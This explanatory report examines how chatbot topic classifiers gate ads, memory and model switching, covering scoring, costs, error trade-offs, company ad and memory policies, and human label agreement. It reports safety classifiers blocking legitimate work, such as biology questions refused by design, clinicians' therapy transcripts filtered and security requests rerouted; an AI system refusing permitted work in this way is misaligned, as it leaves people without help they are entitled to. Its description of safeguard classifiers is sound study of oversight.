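# How Reliable Are the Topic Classifiers That Switch Chatbot Features On and Off Mid-Conversation?

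## How does a topic classifier switch a feature on or off?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot change what they offer during a conversation. They may show an ad under an answer about suitcases but not under one about a miscarriage, save a remark about a football team to long-term memory but not one about a divorce, or switch a user in distress to a different language model. Two pieces of software make these changes. A *sensitivity classifier* scores whether a message or conversation falls in a category the company treats as sensitive, such as health, grief or self-harm. A *feature gate* then allows or withholds the feature (an ad, a memory, a tool, a particular model) based on that score.

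Companies publish little about how their gates work. Microsoft's engineers have given one of the fuller accounts of a live gate, the one that controls ads in Copilot. Much of the remaining engineering detail concerns related systems at Google and Anthropic, which look for requests to help with cyberattacks or weapons. These systems work in much the same way, so they are a fair guide to design and cost, but a poor one to how often a classifier will recognise illness or grief.

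### One message through the gate

Suppose a user spends several *turns* (each a user message and its reply) planning a holiday in Portugal, then asks whether it would be safe to fly two weeks after a second round of chemotherapy. The company sells travel ads, so it could lose revenue if its ad gate blocks them here, but if the gate allows them, one could appear beside a medical question.

The classifier first needs text to read, and the choice matters a good deal. If it reads only the latest message, it will find the chemotherapy this time but nothing on the next turn, when the user asks for "somewhere cheaper". Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *AdsWorldEngine*, the account of Copilot's ad system, that short follow-ups mean nothing without the turns before them. The Copilot gate therefore reads the current message, the earlier conversation, the chatbot's reply and, where policy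 allows, other context about the user. Other designs read only the last few turns. Some also cover text from outside the chat. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks behind its model-switching gate cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger the gate. In the guardrails that Microsoft sells to developers, a classifier can scan the user's input, the chatbot's call to an outside tool, the tool's response and the final output.

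Next comes the score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write this step out for Google DeepMind's cyberattack classifiers. The classifier turns the text X into a raw number f(X), adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ. It marks the text if the result exceeds a *threshold* τ:

σ(f(X) + b) > τ

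A score of 0.7 can be read as a 70% probability only if engineers have checked that seven in ten texts with that score belong to the category. Engineers must also choose how f combines the values the classifier computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) into one number. If f takes an average, a single sentence about chemotherapy will barely change the score of a conversation with forty turns about hotels. One of the designs from Kramár and colleagues uses the highest values instead, so a short alarming passage still strongly affects the score of a long text.

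If the score is 0.83 and the threshold 0.5, the ad gate then leaves the space under the reply empty. A memory gate would skip the write to storage, a tool gate would disable the tool, and a model gate would send the message to a different model. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence for the filters that Amazon's cloud division sells. The system checks the input against all the customer's policies in parallel, to save time. If the input violates one, the system sends the user a prepared message and discards the main model's output. Otherwise the system checks the reply too, then passes it on, replaces it or masks the private details. An ad gate has more time, because the ad can wait until the reply is finished. A gate that switches models has to act before the reply begins, or interrupt it.

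On the next turn, the user says thanks and asks about hotels near the airport. A gate that scores each message separately may now detect nothing sensitive, so a hotel ad appears one turn after chemotherapy came up. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, said that its model switching works message by message and is temporary (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A *hold rule* instead keeps the gate in its sensitive setting for some turns, or for the rest of the chat, after one detection. Anthropic applies one by default. After a switch, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back, which may trigger the same classifier again because the message that triggered it is still in the chat.

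### The kinds of classifier, and what they cost

The oldest kind of topic classifier is a keyword list. The software checks the text for listed words or patterns and reports whether it found a match, with no graded score. This is almost instant and costs next to nothing; AWS's price list for *Amazon Bedrock* shows word filters as free. But the software can't take meaning into account, so a list containing "cancer" will flag a horoscope for that star sign and miss a user who writes only that their oncologist called.

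A small trained model learns from thousands of texts that people have labeled as sensitive or ordinary. Training adjusts the model's weights until its scores fit the labels. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes models of this kind that sort text into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each at four levels of severity. The least expensive version is a *probe*, a very small model that reads the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers the chatbot computes as it processes a message. Because the chatbot computes these numbers anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the running cost. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language model doing the same job, with comparable accuracy on cyberattack requests.

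The third kind is a large language model that reads a company's written policy on what counts as sensitive and applies it to the conversation. This suits rules that depend on context. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies*, for instance, the decision depends on the subject of a chat, whether it is central, and whether the user discloses a sensitive personal situation, which no word list could assess. The company can also change the rule by editing the policy instead of labelling new data. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that these two open models, built for this purpose, take enough time and computing power that running them on everything is hard, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform them.

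In practice, trained models and language models overlap. Copilot's ad gate, for example, is a 30-billion-parameter language model that Microsoft trained on 27,000 labelled conversations. It runs alongside fixed rules on policy and privacy.

List prices differ less between the kinds of classifier than one might expect. In August 2026, AWS charged $0.15 per 1,000 units for its topic filter, with each unit holding up to 1,000 characters. A million checks on 1,000 tokens of conversation each, or roughly 4,000 characters of English, therefore cost $600. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, reading the same text plus a 2,000-token policy and writing 300 tokens of reasoning, would cost about $270 per million checks at AWS's US prices, and the larger one about $630. These prices include the seller's margin, so they are only a rough guide to computing cost. At $600 per million, a service that checked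 a billion turns a day would pay $600,000 a day, which is why engineers try hard to run the expensive classifier as rarely as they can.

Some systems use a cascade, in which a fast classifier screens the text and a slower model checks only part of it. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. Text that scores below the lower one passes, text that scores above the upper one is marked, and only text in between goes to a full language model. In their tests, about 8% of cases went to the language model, and the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. OpenAI likewise uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower policy-reading model checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the savings for Anthropic's weapons classifiers. An early version added about 23% to computing costs. A later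 design cost 1.5 times as much as that version, and a two-stage cascade with probes then cut the later design's cost by a factor of 40, which would bring the overhead down to about 1%.

A check that finishes before the user sees anything also delays the answer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default for streamed replies. The system holds each piece until it has been scanned, which is slower but more accurate than the asynchronous mode AWS also offers. If a developer's user has come under suspicion, OpenAI may hold back an entire streamed reply and release it only if further checks pass.

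### Counting the errors

A classifier can be wrong in two ways. A *miss*, or false negative, is a sensitive conversation that it passes as ordinary. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is an ordinary conversation that it marks as sensitive.

Suppose 5% of 1,000,000 conversations are truly sensitive. This share is the *prevalence*, and it gives 50,000 sensitive conversations and 950,000 ordinary ones. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the sensitive ones, a share called its *recall*. It then marks 45,000 of them and misses 5,000. If it also wrongly marks 2% of the ordinary ones, its *false alarm rate*, that adds 19,000 false alarms, for a total of 64,000 marked conversations. Its *precision*, the share of marked conversations that are truly sensitive, is 45,000 divided by 64,000, or about 70%.

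Even with this low false alarm rate, three in ten marks are wrong, because ordinary conversations outnumber sensitive ones nineteen to one. Precision falls as the subject gets rarer, reaching 31% at a prevalence of 1% with the same recall and false alarm rate. Overall accuracy hides the problem. The classifier in the example is right 97.6% of the time, but one that never marked anything would be right 95% of the time and would miss every sensitive conversation.

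Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row below is the example just given. The other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same classifier at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 5% | 2,500 | 47,500 | 50% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 5,000 | 19,000 | 70% |
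| Higher | 80% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 4,750 | 89% |

As the threshold comes down, each miss avoided brings more false alarms. Moving from the higher setting to the middle one adds about three false alarms for each miss avoided, and moving from the middle one to the lower one adds more than eleven. A company should choose the lower setting over the middle one only if it thinks one miss does more harm than eleven false alarms.

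Zuo and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Copilot's ad gate. Their labels are reversed, so a "positive" is a turn that suits an ad and a false positive is a misplaced ad. Compared with a prompted GPT-5, the gate's rate of misplaced ads was 75% lower after a first round of training, but it also found 17% fewer of the turns that suited an ad. After a second round, which penalized each kind of error, the rate was 39% lower than GPT-5's and the gate found no fewer suitable turns. A better classifier can therefore reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. However, these results are all relative to GPT-5, and the underlying error rates are unpublished. The figures also cover every unsuitable turn, including plain requests for information such as which shade of concealer to choose, without separating out the sensitive ones.

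### Which error is worse, and what happens in doubt

In advertising, most people would agree that a miss is worse than a false alarm. A miss puts an ad beside someone's illness or bereavement, while a false alarm loses the company the income from one ad. Zuo and colleagues build this difference into the training of Copilot's gate. A correct decision earns 1 point, withholding a suitable ad loses 1, and showing an unsuitable one loses 2. If p is the probability that an ad is suitable, showing it earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average and withholding it earns (1 − p) − p, so showing it scores higher only when p is above 0.6. With equal penalties the threshold would be 0.5, so the larger penalty makes the gate only slightly more cautious. A gate that followed these rewards exactly would still show an ad with a 39% chance of being unsuitable, unless one of the fixed rules stopped it.

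Memory errors last longer than ad errors, since a misplaced ad is gone by the next turn, but a private fact stored by mistake can come up weeks later in an unrelated chat. Other features can also use that fact. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that when a user has memory and ad personalisation on, ChatGPT may draw on memories and recent chats to select an ad. If the classifier raises a false alarm, the chatbot forgets something the user wanted it to keep, such as an allergy, and the user has to repeat it.

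With tools, a false alarm can be the more serious error because it stops someone's work. Müller (2025), a developer writing on a Microsoft support forum, reported that a self-harm filter was blocking transcripts of therapy sessions that licensed clinicians had to document. The transcripts really were about self-harm, but the use was legitimate. Although this was a content filter on a business service and not a gate in a consumer chatbot, the mechanism would be the same.

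Model switching is harder to generalise about because companies do it for opposite reasons. OpenAI moves emotional conversations to a model it considers better suited to them, so a miss leaves a distressed person with the ordinary model, and a false alarm changes the chatbot's voice for someone who didn't ask for it. Anthropic moves risky requests to a *less* capable model, so a false alarm gives the user a worse answer, and a miss could in the worst case help someone build a weapon. One score should therefore not switch every feature at the same threshold. For example, a company might reasonably remove ads from a conversation with a 30% chance of being sensitive but leave its tools on.

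A classifier needs a default for requests it is unsure about, and Anthropic has been unusually open about its own. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are very probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. The company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions inside the blocked area, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and moved the boundary. Biology-related switches fell by about 85% in its tests, so most of the original switches had been due to caution. Anthropic did not publish how the number of misses changed, only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

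Sometimes the classifier returns no score because it has crashed or is too slow. If Microsoft's content filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered, and the response includes an error message that developers can check for. OpenAI takes the opposite approach when it reviews the ads themselves, and does not run an ad that its systems cannot evaluate. An ad gate that followed Microsoft's default would show ads beside unchecked conversations whenever its classifier failed.

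## Which chatbot features depend on the topic, and what have companies promised?

Companies have written far more about where they show ads than about what their chatbots remember or when they switch models. OpenAI's ad policy is the most detailed. OpenAI revised it seven times between March and November 2026, and classification became harder over that period.

### From banned topics to personal situations

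OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would bring ads to ChatGPT. It began testing them in the United States on February 9, with adults on its free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". A classifier could apply most of this rule by recognising the subject. For example, a question about which vitamin tablets are easiest to swallow and one about flying after chemotherapy are both about health, so neither should have had an ad under it.

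In April, OpenAI loosened the rule so that chats seeking medical, legal or financial advice were no longer "categorically blocked from ads by default", though sensitive conversations remained off limits. OpenAI's changelog describes this as a more precise approach to some kinds of regulated advice. Before April, the default block would have kept ads out even if a classifier identified a medical topic but missed that the user was seriously ill. Since then, the same error can put an ad beside the conversation.

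The text of November 20, 2026, which OpenAI presents as a clarification of existing policy, sorts unsuitable conversations into two groups. The first, "brand-unsafe contexts", mostly protects advertisers. Its examples include graphic violence, hate, fraud, weapons, gambling, profanity, political campaigning and conversations centred on disasters or wars. The second, "sensitive user contexts", protects the person typing, and has three examples:

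- **Emotional dependence:** an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, for instance one that displaces human support.
- **Mental and personal health:** a sensitive condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, or significant mental distress in a specific person.
- **Personal vulnerability:** a real person's grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, unstable housing, serious illness, urgent legal trouble or serious financial hardship.

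OpenAI's tests of whether a subject is central and whether the user discloses a personal situation are loosely worded, which leaves the classifier a lot of discretion. A passing reference does not "necessarily" rule out an ad, and an educational or fictional framing does not "automatically" allow one.

The Portugal traveller from the previous section asks about flying after chemotherapy. The central subject is travel, which favours an ad, but the user has also disclosed a serious illness, which counts against one. OpenAI does not publish how it weighs the two, although the examples suggest that no ad should appear. A student who asks how chemotherapy works in order to write a biology essay doesn't disclose anyone's illness, so an ad would probably be acceptable even though the whole chat is about cancer treatment. A neighbour's cancer is harder to classify, because the health example extends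 only to close friends, while the vulnerability example covers any "real person" with a serious health condition.

The written promise on politics has also narrowed. In February the excluded topic was "politics". The November examples cover political advocacy, persuasion, campaigning and mobilisation, along with conversations focused on contentious social issues. A question about how a bill becomes law fits the old description but does not clearly fit the new one. In October 2026, OpenAI still answered "No" on its user help page to the question of whether ads appear in sensitive chats, and listed personal health, mental health and politics as excluded. Someone who read only that page would expect stricter exclusions than the policy describes.

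### Why the boundary is worth money

OpenAI has also started accepting more kinds of ads, and some of the new advertisers would most like to reach people whose conversations are close to topics where ads aren't allowed. In the United States, it may approve ads for hospitals, medical tests, health insurance, mortgages and personal loans, case by case. Since August, licensed lawyers have also been able to advertise, including for immigration and personal injury work.

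One user might ask ChatGPT to compare personal loans for a new kitchen, and another might ask because their rent is two months overdue. A lender would want to advertise to both, but the policy allows an ad only for the first. The conversations may differ by a single sentence, which the classifier has to weigh more heavily than the rest of the chat.

OpenAI's rules on ad content provide some protection when the classifier misses a topic. The company does not accept ads for debt settlement or credit repair, or health ads that prey on distress, so the second user should not see one of those. An ordinary loan ad could still appear.

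OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, so wrongly blocking one of these ads costs the company a few dollars at most, and nothing if the user would not have clicked. The total is larger. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, and a classifier that blocked ads on every medical, legal and financial question would give up part of that.

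### How ChatGPT's ad system reads a conversation

In October 2026, OpenAI described how it chooses ads for ChatGPT, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to look up possible ads. A specially trained language model interprets the chat and selects candidates. Separate checks assess each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, while other filters apply targeting and policy rules. An auction determines placement and price. Finally, the system can suppress an ad that it flags as inappropriate or that arrives too late to display.

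Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the language model interprets what a user wants across several turns. In the Portugal chat, it could therefore connect "somewhere cheaper" with hotels. This is evidence about how ChatGPT chooses an ad, but only indirect evidence about how it decides whether to show one. The sensitivity check might use the same turns or fewer. The published sequence also doesn't specify whether a hold rule keeps ads away after a disclosure.

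Running the ad system separately from the chatbot keeps ad delays and failures from holding up the answer, and late ads are dropped.

Personalised ads can also draw on memories, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. The placement rules control where an ad appears, not what it is based on. Someone might discuss a divorce on Monday and ask for small-kitchen ideas on Thursday. The rules would allow an ad in Thursday's chat, but it is unclear from the ad policy and the help page whether Monday's chat could help select it. OpenAI promises guardrails against narrow targeting and says that advertisers never receive chats, memories or sensitive information. Users can turn personalisation off or use a Temporary Chat, which has no ads.

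OpenAI has closed this second route in most of Europe for now, since personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) likewise describes ads chosen from the topic of the current conversation, not from past chats or memories. What users there disclosed in an old chat should therefore not affect the ads they see later, but the classifier can still misjudge the current chat. Ads launched in the United Kingdom on August 11, advertisers across Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa could buy them directly from August 31, and the programme had reached 89 countries by late October. The classifier therefore has to handle many more languages.

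OpenAI uses a second classifier to keep ads away from children. It shows no ads to accounts that it identifies as belonging to someone under 18, and it predicts the user's age when the stated age is not enough. The prediction is based on the age of the account, the times of day when the person uses it, usage patterns and the general topics they discuss. A teenager whom the model mistakes for an adult may see ads however well the sensitivity classifier works, while the opposite mistake only means that an adult sees no ads.

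### What OpenAI reports about its own mistakes

OpenAI acknowledges of its ad review that "no review system is perfect". It looks for misses through monitoring and user reports, and may pause an ad while it investigates a serious case. It publishes no miss rate or false alarm rate for ad placement.

In March 2026 the company reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure the classifier's error rate. A grieving user may ignore a misplaced ad instead of dismissing it, and when the classifier wrongly blocks an ad, there is nothing to dismiss. User reports also miss any errors that people don't notice or don't bother to report.

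Outside companies may later test the gate. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced work on new ways to assess whether ad placements suit a brand. The pilots involve DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two companies that check where ads appear, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Lidiane Jones, who runs Integral Ad Science, said its evaluation would cover a broad range of scenarios while keeping real users' conversations private. She seems to be describing a test on constructed conversations, which could show which kinds of chat the gate misclassifies but not how often those chats occur among real users. The test would also serve advertisers first, and they may disagree with patients about which placements are safe.

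Some advertisers can already add "Negative Phrases" to keep their ads out of conversations they want to avoid. An airline, for example, might exclude conversations about plane crashes. The phrases do not help a distressed user whose conversation matches none of them.

### Ads at Meta, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

In October 2025 Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI chatbot to personalise the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It promised to exclude conversations about religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

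OpenAI's rule keeps ads away from sensitive conversations, while Meta's keeps those conversations from influencing ads elsewhere. Errors under Meta's rule are therefore harder for users to notice. A person who sees a clinic's ad directly under a question about infertility can tell what went wrong. If the ad appears in their Instagram feed a week later, the cause could be the chat, a web search or chance.

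Meta's list names health but not grief, debt or divorce, which OpenAI's category of personal vulnerability would cover if they were serious enough. But a fixed list of subjects is easier to apply than a judgement about someone's circumstances. Meta gave no error rate with the announcement.

Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Its general advertising rules restrict ad targeting based on sensitive interests, including health conditions and personal hardship. Like Meta's, this restriction limits what an ad can be based on, but it does not by itself stop an untargeted ad from appearing beside a sensitive question.

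Microsoft has disclosed more about the system that decides when Copilot can show ads than OpenAI has about its own, but it reported the rate of misplaced ads only relative to GPT-5's. A rate 39% below GPT-5's could mean 6.1% against 10%, or 0.61% against 1%.

Anthropic has kept Claude free of ads. In February 2026, it said this was partly because an appreciable share of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal. Without ads, there is no topic classifier that could mistakenly allow them in those conversations, though Anthropic also gives up the revenue.

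### What the chatbot remembers

The public rules on memory are much shorter and leave more to the chatbot. When OpenAI introduced memory in February 2024, it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. This differs from the ad gate in two ways. The restraint comes at least partly from how OpenAI trains the chatbot, so there may be no separate classifier whose errors anyone could count. The user can also override it, which makes sense for something like a nut allergy.

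A chatbot may be able to use a detail later even if a rule keeps it from saving that detail. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to refer to past conversations as well as to its list of saved memories. A remark about depression might never enter that list and still influence an answer months later, because the original chat remains available. Users therefore can't tell from the list alone whether ChatGPT can still use what they said about their health.

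OpenAI took another approach with ChatGPT Health, which it announced in January 2026. ChatGPT Health is a separate space within ChatGPT with its own memory, and OpenAI said that health information from it would not flow back into ordinary chats. ChatGPT can suggest moving there when a user starts a health conversation elsewhere. The separation protects what a user enters in that space, but if someone mentions a diagnosis while planning a holiday in an ordinary chat, protection still depends on ChatGPT detecting the health topic.

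In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a person's Gmail, photos and other Google services. Google said that Gemini aims to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, but will discuss that data if the user asks. This promise covers how Gemini uses the data, so Gemini could have access to an email from an oncologist and still be expected not to bring it up in a chat about restaurants. It is hard to test whether Gemini has made an assumption, because a suggestion of a quiet restaurant close to home might reflect the user's illness or just be a good suggestion.

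Anthropic said less about specific categories. When it extended Claude's memory to more subscribers in October 2025, it said it had tested the feature on sensitive wellbeing topics, including whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, and had adjusted it as a result. These precautions do not amount to a promise that Claude will leave health out of its memory. None of the three companies published an error rate with these announcements.

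### Switching models and ending conversations

OpenAI said in early September 2025 that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. It began testing the switch later that month. By then, Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress. It could include a conversation with someone who is sad about a dead pet but not in any danger.

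Much of the trouble came from how broad the trigger was. Some users had chosen an older model, GPT-4o, because they liked its manner, but a different model answered when they wrote about their feelings. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users had little reason to ask unless they suspected a switch. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the switch away from that model no longer happens.

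In October 2025 OpenAI published test results on how well its models responded in conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance. Those results measure the replies but don't measure how often the router failed to send a distressed person to the intended model, or how often it switched someone who was only writing a sad short story.

Cybersecurity requests can instead be switched to a less capable model. When OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said it would send requests with signs of elevated cyber risk to GPT-5.2. Defenders and attackers often ask for the same things, such as a way to find flaws in a program, so a classifier that reads only the text will stop some legitimate work. OpenAI let security professionals regain access by verifying their identity, which reduces the harm from false alarms but doesn't make the classifier more accurate.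 Anthropic's current switch for risky requests, described in the previous section, lasts until the user changes the model back.

Anthropic has come closer than most companies to publishing an error rate for live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that their improved weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of production traffic. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, the false alarm rate cannot have been much higher than 0.05%. However, the figure doesn't measure how often the classifiers missed dangerous requests, and it applies to a system with a narrow set of targets, which are much better defined than grief or illness.

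*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can now take the most drastic action, ending the conversation, when a chat is fixated on violence. Teenagers will also lose access to practical details about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. This rule depends on the topic and the user's age, so a harmless question from a young hunter would trigger it by design. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison. We can't calculate precision or recall from this count without knowing how many chats OpenAI's systems flagged and roughly how many real threats they missed. OpenAI is due to begin publishing regular reports in early 2027.

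The table sets out the main gates and the error figures that accompany the companies' descriptions of them.

| Feature | Trigger | Action | Error rate published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads in ChatGPT | Brand-unsafe subject or sensitive personal situation | No ad | No |
| Ads in Copilot | Turn unsuitable for an ad | No ad | Only relative to GPT-5 |
| Ads based on Meta AI chats | Seven listed topics | Topic not used to choose ads | No |
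| ChatGPT memory | Sensitive details such as health | Not saved proactively | No |
| Gemini's use of personal data | Sensitive data such as health | No proactive assumptions | No |
| ChatGPT model, emotional topics | Sensitive or emotional message | Temporary switch to another model | No |
| OpenAI's Codex model | Suspected cyber risk | Less capable model | No |
| Claude model | Suspected risky request | Less capable model until the user switches back | Only the fall in biology-related switches |

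## How closely do classifiers match human judgement, and do people agree with each other?

A company works out its classifier's error rate by counting how often the classifier disagrees with the right answers, which usually come from people who read each conversation and label it sensitive or ordinary. The error rate therefore depends on what the labellers were looking for and whether they would agree with each other.

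### Three chats that are hard to label

A novelist asks how a widow might behave in the week after her husband's funeral. A nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. A man whose doctor now lets him jog after a heart attack in the spring asks which running shoes to buy.

| Chat | Is the subject health or grief? | Does the user disclose something personal? | Is the request harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
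| Novelist | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Runner | Only partly | Yes | No |

A classifier trained to detect health and grief would flag the novelist and the nurse, and might not flag the runner. If it were judged against labels for personal disclosure instead, all three decisions would count as errors, even though the classifier had done what it was trained to do. Both subject and disclosure matter under OpenAI's ad policy, so anyone labelling chats under it has to weigh one against the other. When OpenAI first announced ads, information systems lecturer Raffaele Ciriello objected in the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the company had not made clear how broadly it would define "health".

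Published test sets also differ in what they count as sensitive. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that the health company Verily built to detect mental health crises. Half of their 1,800 simulated messages were about non-crisis health topics, including lab results, medication pickups and chronic conditions. A perfect crisis filter would let all of these through, but a classifier meant to keep ads out of health conversations would need to flag most of them.

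Experts may also revise a definition as they work. In *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how language models handle crises, the expert panel added a category for risk-taking after noticing that its scheme had no place for such messages. If users decided what counts as sensitive, the category could cover almost everything. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of survey respondents rated chatbot conversations in general as sensitive or highly sensitive.

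### How often do people agree?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two people give the same label, but it makes them look better than they are when one label is rare. Suppose two people each mark 5% of conversations as sensitive at random, without reading a word. Both will say "ordinary" 90.25% of the time and "sensitive" 0.25% of the time, so they will agree on 90.5% of the conversations. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

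κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two labellers who choose at random score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar scale and also works for larger groups in which not everyone rates every item.

Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score a lot. Sword Health, a digital health company, had clinicians label turns in mental health conversations for risk. They agreed unanimously on 94.4% of turns, but alpha was only 0.57, because 96.3% of the turns were safe and much of the agreement could have come from chance. Kappa can understate agreement when one label dominates. In *AROMA* (2026), a study of support conversations, one pair of raters agreed on the type of support offered in 81% of segments, but kappa was only 0.33. A statistic designed for lopsided categories gave the same pair a score of 0.74. A company that reports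 agreement should therefore give the raw percentage and the share of each label as well as kappa.

People agree most when the question is narrow and the evidence is explicit. Two clinicians reached a κ of 0.99 on the Verily messages, but 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), two researchers checked 2,250 messages for details that each participant had listed in advance as sensitive, so they only had to decide whether a listed detail appeared. They reached 0.92 after two rounds of refining their guideline.

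Reviewers can also agree closely about real conversations if the category is clear. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians looked for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations from Ash, a mental health chatbot, and agreed on 332 of 343 cases.

Agreement is much lower on broader questions. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, sorted messages to ChatGPT by topic, which is close to what a topic gate does. According to Thoughtful Technologist's commentary on the study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers checked their classifiers against human labels on just 149 conversations, and the human labellers agreed with each other on topic at a κ of 0.46. Some categories, such as "Practical Guidance" and "Seeking Information", overlap heavily, so people might agree more often on whether a chat is about health.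 As with Copilot's gate, single messages often lacked context, so the classifier could also read the previous ten messages, according to one of the study's co-authors on forklightning.

People disagree more about privacy than about topic. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, asked 677 people in 45 countries to rate texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The 250 texts included medical questions, mental health posts, requests for legal advice and restaurant reviews, and about 55 people rated each one. Agreement (alpha) was 0.39 across the whole group and averaged 0.54 between pairs of raters. Some of the disagreement was regional, with an alpha of 0.49 among North Americans and 0.31 among Africans, so a company that hires all its labellers in one place may see more agreement than exists among its users.

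### When clinicians judge the replies

Much of the best-known evidence on expert disagreement concerns the chatbot's replies rather than the user's messages. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If they judged half the replies desirable, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54, but if they judged 80% desirable, it would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI published neither κ nor the split. The figure also doesn't measure how often the clinicians would agree that a conversation was sensitive, which may be an easier question.

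*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much worse agreement. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually call reliability below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies to suicidal thoughts than about those on most other subjects.

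Interviews showed why the psychiatrists disagreed. One gave good marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 96% of the cases where the more lenient psychiatrist gave a reply 4 out of 5 for boundaries, the stricter one gave it 2. Each applied their own standard consistently, so more training on the scale would probably not have made them agree.

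People seem to agree more when the questions are more specific. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, three clinicians rated the safety of individual chatbot turns, but their agreement was so low (κ of about 0.03) that the researchers discarded those labels. Agreement was about 0.64 when the same clinicians checked the final replies in the same conversations against a list of criteria.

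Agreement on labels for an ad gate would probably fall between these extremes. Whether a user mentions suicide is a narrow question, but whether someone's financial hardship is serious, or whether a heart attack is central to a chat about shoes, depends more on the labeller's own standards. Zuo and colleagues wrote guidelines for the people who labelled conversations for Copilot's gate but do not report how often those people agreed.

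Language models can stand in for human raters on some of these tasks. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), agreement between clinicians and a GPT-4o judge was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians. Agreement with the model was higher when the simulated user disclosed a lot or was at imminent risk, so the model was a better substitute in clear cases than in borderline ones.

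### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a share *e* of the reference labels is wrong at random, and a classifier gives the truly correct answer a share *a* of the time. With only two possible labels, the classifier matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

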